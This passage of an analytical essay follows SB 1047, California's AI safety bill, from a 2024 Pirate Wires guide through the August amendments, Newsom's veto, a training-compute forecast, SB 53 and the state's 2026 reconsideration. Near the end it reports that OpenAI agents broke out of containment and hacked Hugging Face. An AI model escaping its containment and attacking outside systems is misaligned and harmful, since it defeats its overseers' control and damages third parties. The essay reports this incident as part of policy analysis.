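Pirate Wires also reported on the campaign as news. *Groundswell of Opposition to CA's AI Bill as it Nears Vote* appeared on 13 August, with a subtitle saying that criticism had "reached a fever pitch". The audio edition credits the magazine, not an individual writer. The article calls the July guide "our primer", but that phrase doesn't identify Friedman as the author, because any colleague could have written it and Gorrell had used almost the same words. Without better evidence, the article's opinions should be attributed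 to the magazine rather than to her.

The article opens with the previous week's white papers, op-eds and open letters from Silicon Valley, universities and Washington. According to Pirate Wires (2024), critics objected to "strategically ambiguous" language, criminal penalties and a kill switch, all of which they expected to hurt innovation and California's economy. The article then describes a 14-page letter to Wiener from Jaikumar Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, who argued that some of Wiener's legal claims in July did not fit a plain reading of the bill, and that the bill favoured closed models over open-source ones.

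Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote Wiener a letter dated 2 August, which is very probably the same one. The firm was replying to the open letter of 1 July from which Friedman took her "smugly replied" quotation. It was more polite than most of the coverage, calling Wiener's wish to protect Californians "a laudable goal, to be sure" before predicting that his bill would weaken America's lead in AI.

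### Chatbot bias and AI culture

Friedman has no known signed article on bias in AI systems. Her closest work for Pirate Wires is about San Francisco's spending on diversity programmes. The guide is her only known signed article on AI from before the veto. Her 2025 pieces in the RealClearBooks archive are about life in San Francisco, including an unauthorised tree swing and two French brothers' plan for a twenty-metre titanium statue.

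The magazine's best-known article on AI bias is Mike Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, published in March 2024. Solana blamed Google's internal diversity politics for the behaviour of its Gemini image generator, which had produced historically absurd pictures and often would not depict white people.

Two 2026 essays in City Journal come closer to AI culture, but it is unconfirmed whether Friedman wrote either. The first discusses Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* and criticises a politics that gives more weight to the harms of new technology than to what is lost by not building it. It also complains in passing that Hao leaves out Google's "woke AI" model. The second discusses the fear among San Francisco's technology workers that AI will push them into a "permanent underclass". It suggests that the fear comes partly from walking past homeless addicts on the way to work, and it blames state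 policy for the addicts' condition. Both essays, especially the second, fit Friedman's usual subjects, but several people write about San Francisco and technology for the magazine, so the subject matter is not enough to show that she wrote either.

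## What happened after the guide was published

Friedman's guide predicted that SB 1047 would pass easily with few changes to its text, and that several AI models would cross its computing threshold within about a year. She made no prediction about Newsom's decision. The bill did pass easily, but its text changed more than she expected. Her computing forecast is harder to judge, and the trend behind it is no longer a reliable way to tell which models are at the frontier.

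### Passage and the August amendments

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 by 48 votes to 16. The Senate had to vote again because the Assembly had changed the text. It approved the bill the next day by 30 to 9, with more opposition than in May, when only one senator had voted against it.

Friedman had written that the July version was "unlikely to undergo significant further modification". Four weeks later, on 15 August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with more than a dozen changes. Zvi traces many of them to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had offered to support the bill if it was amended. Calvin lists the changes from the sponsors' perspective in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

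They met the objection about sworn statements most fully. They removed the perjury penalty and replaced the yearly certificate with a "statement of compliance" sent to the Attorney General. An officer who lied in it would have faced only the existing law on giving false documents to public agencies. But a senior officer would still have had to sign, so Ng's question about doing so in good conscience still applied.

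The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text, also removed the Frontier Model Division but gave its main powers over developers to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency would have reset the computing thresholds, issued safety guidance and written rules for auditors. Those rules would have been binding, whereas the Division could only have issued guidance on auditing. The final text kept the Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's work and enlarged it from five members to nine. All nine would have been appointees, so Friedman's complaint about unelected officials still applied. Members would have been limited to eight consecutive years, which addressed the Context Fund's point about terms. The final text omitted advising the governor on AI emergencies and drafting jury instructions, two of the powers Friedman had called most controversial.

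The amendments partly addressed her objection that the bill's duties were vague. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and the bill listed what a court should weigh in judging it, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models. That would have given companies a benchmark. But the bill still required developers to protect their models in ways "appropriate in light of the risks", the phrase Ng had singled out. The amendments did not narrow the bill's reach beyond California.

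Some of the changes made the bill stricter. Outside audits would have started in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have had to publish redacted copies of their safety protocols and audit reports. But another change would have let the Attorney General seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This was probably the largest concession, because a developer could not have been fined for skimping on testing alone.

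### Newsom's veto

Friedman gave evidence both ways on whether Newsom would sign SB 1047. The year before, he had vetoed a bill that would have effectively banned autonomous trucks, and he had warned against over-regulating AI. As evidence that he might sign, she cited language in a recent budget deal about resources for generative AI projects. That was weak evidence, since a governor can buy AI for state agencies without wanting to regulate its developers. Newsom also came under pressure from eight of California's members of Congress, who took the unusual step of intervening on a state bill, as Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

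Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before the deadline. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

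Neither of these points was among Friedman's main complaints. She had called computing power a "rough proxy" for capability, which is close to Newsom's point about small models, but she did not object to the bill on that ground. His point about uses resembles Ng's argument that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI, which she had left out of the guide. Newsom mentioned the new board without criticising it, and did not mention vague duties or sworn statements. He came close to contradicting her on the bill's reach, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

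Newsom's reasons for the veto were somewhat at odds. A law that covered small but dangerous models would have applied to some of the startups that opponents most wanted to protect. A law that regulated how AI is used might have avoided this problem, but he did not describe one. Wiener made a similar complaint in his reply, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, writing that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change it.

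### The computing forecast

Friedman's forecast assumed that the largest training run used about 5 × 10^25 operations and that this number would grow four- to fivefold a year. Compute that grows by a factor of *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln *g* years, so the largest run should have reached 10^26 operations after 0.43 to 0.5 years. After a full year it would have reached between 2 and 2.5 × 10^26, which left some time for slower developers to reach 10^26 as well.

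At least one model seems to have crossed the 10^26 threshold by July 2025. Outside estimates put Grok 3, released by Elon Musk's xAI in February 2025, well above it. In a statement that Willison (2025) posted on his blog in March, Anthropic said that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use in training, so it is uncertain whether "several" models had crossed the threshold by July.

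In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on X that the totals include training after a model's initial run. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, in the Mythos and Fable series, may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

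If Friedman's growth rate had held from July 2024 to December 2026, the largest training run would now use between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10^27 operations, or 14 to 24 times the threshold. Some developer may have trained a model that large. But Anthropic has been releasing leading models trained with less compute than the threshold, and Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities.

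SB 1047 would have missed those models unless regulators lowered the threshold. The final bill required the Government Operations Agency to update the threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Friedman had presented such discretion as a power to change the rules at will, but without it the bill would have depended on a threshold that was going out of date. Newsom's doubts about judging danger by size also seem better founded than they did in 2024, although he was thinking of small specialised models and these are general ones.

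### SB 53

After the veto, Wiener based a new bill on recommendations from a group of experts Newsom had convened. His July 2025 announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes their approach as "trust, but verify". Newsom signed the bill, SB 53, that September as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened it after the technology industry lobbied them.

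| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; fullest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
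| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| New oversight board | Nine members | None |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

The new law kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute. It also kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, even though Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on size. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that fine-tuning and other later training count toward the threshold. By Anthropic's account of its training compute, the smaller Claude models would still fall below it.

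The burden on developers changed most. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that SB 53 sets no particular standards. Developers must say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fines are also smaller. A developer that spent $120 million on computing could have owed twelve times as much for a first violation of SB 1047 as the maximum fine for violating SB 53 given in Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

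Friedman has no known signed article or public statement on AI policy since the veto, so her view of SB 53 is unknown. Most of her objections to SB 1047 would be weak objections to SB 53. The law requires companies to describe their own practices, which they can hardly call impossibly vague, and no officer has to swear each year that a company's models are safe. It created no board, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to its definitions. An opponent could more easily argue that the law requires too little.

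Her objection about reach still applies, since SB 53 also binds companies based outside California. The problem of states writing rules for a national industry, which she only hinted at in 2024, has grown. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, lists New York and Illinois along with California as states with laws on frontier models. The Trump administration wants a single national policy instead. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, among others.

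### California's second thoughts in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That year, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Pho, the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, and Wiener said Newsom should have gone with the original draft. The incident exposed an awkward gap in a law that GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy.

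SB 1047 might well have required a report if the model was above the bill's threshold. Friedman's guide had left out the condition that a reportable incident must increase the risk of a critical harm. An escape followed by a hack could well have met that condition, though OpenAI could have disputed this.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. According to Moses, Newsom asked for recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. He also told agencies to speed up two new laws on AI auditing. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and the other creates a registry of auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers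 to have an audit.

The recommendations came out on 18 November and go further than SB 1047 did. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 mainly required developers to be able to carry one out. It could also limit the use of AI systems to design their successors without human input.

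These proposals are not law. If the legislature adopted them, Friedman's complaint about the power of unelected officials would apply more strongly than it did to SB 1047. Her complaint about vagueness might not, because state standards could specify much more exactly what developers had to do.
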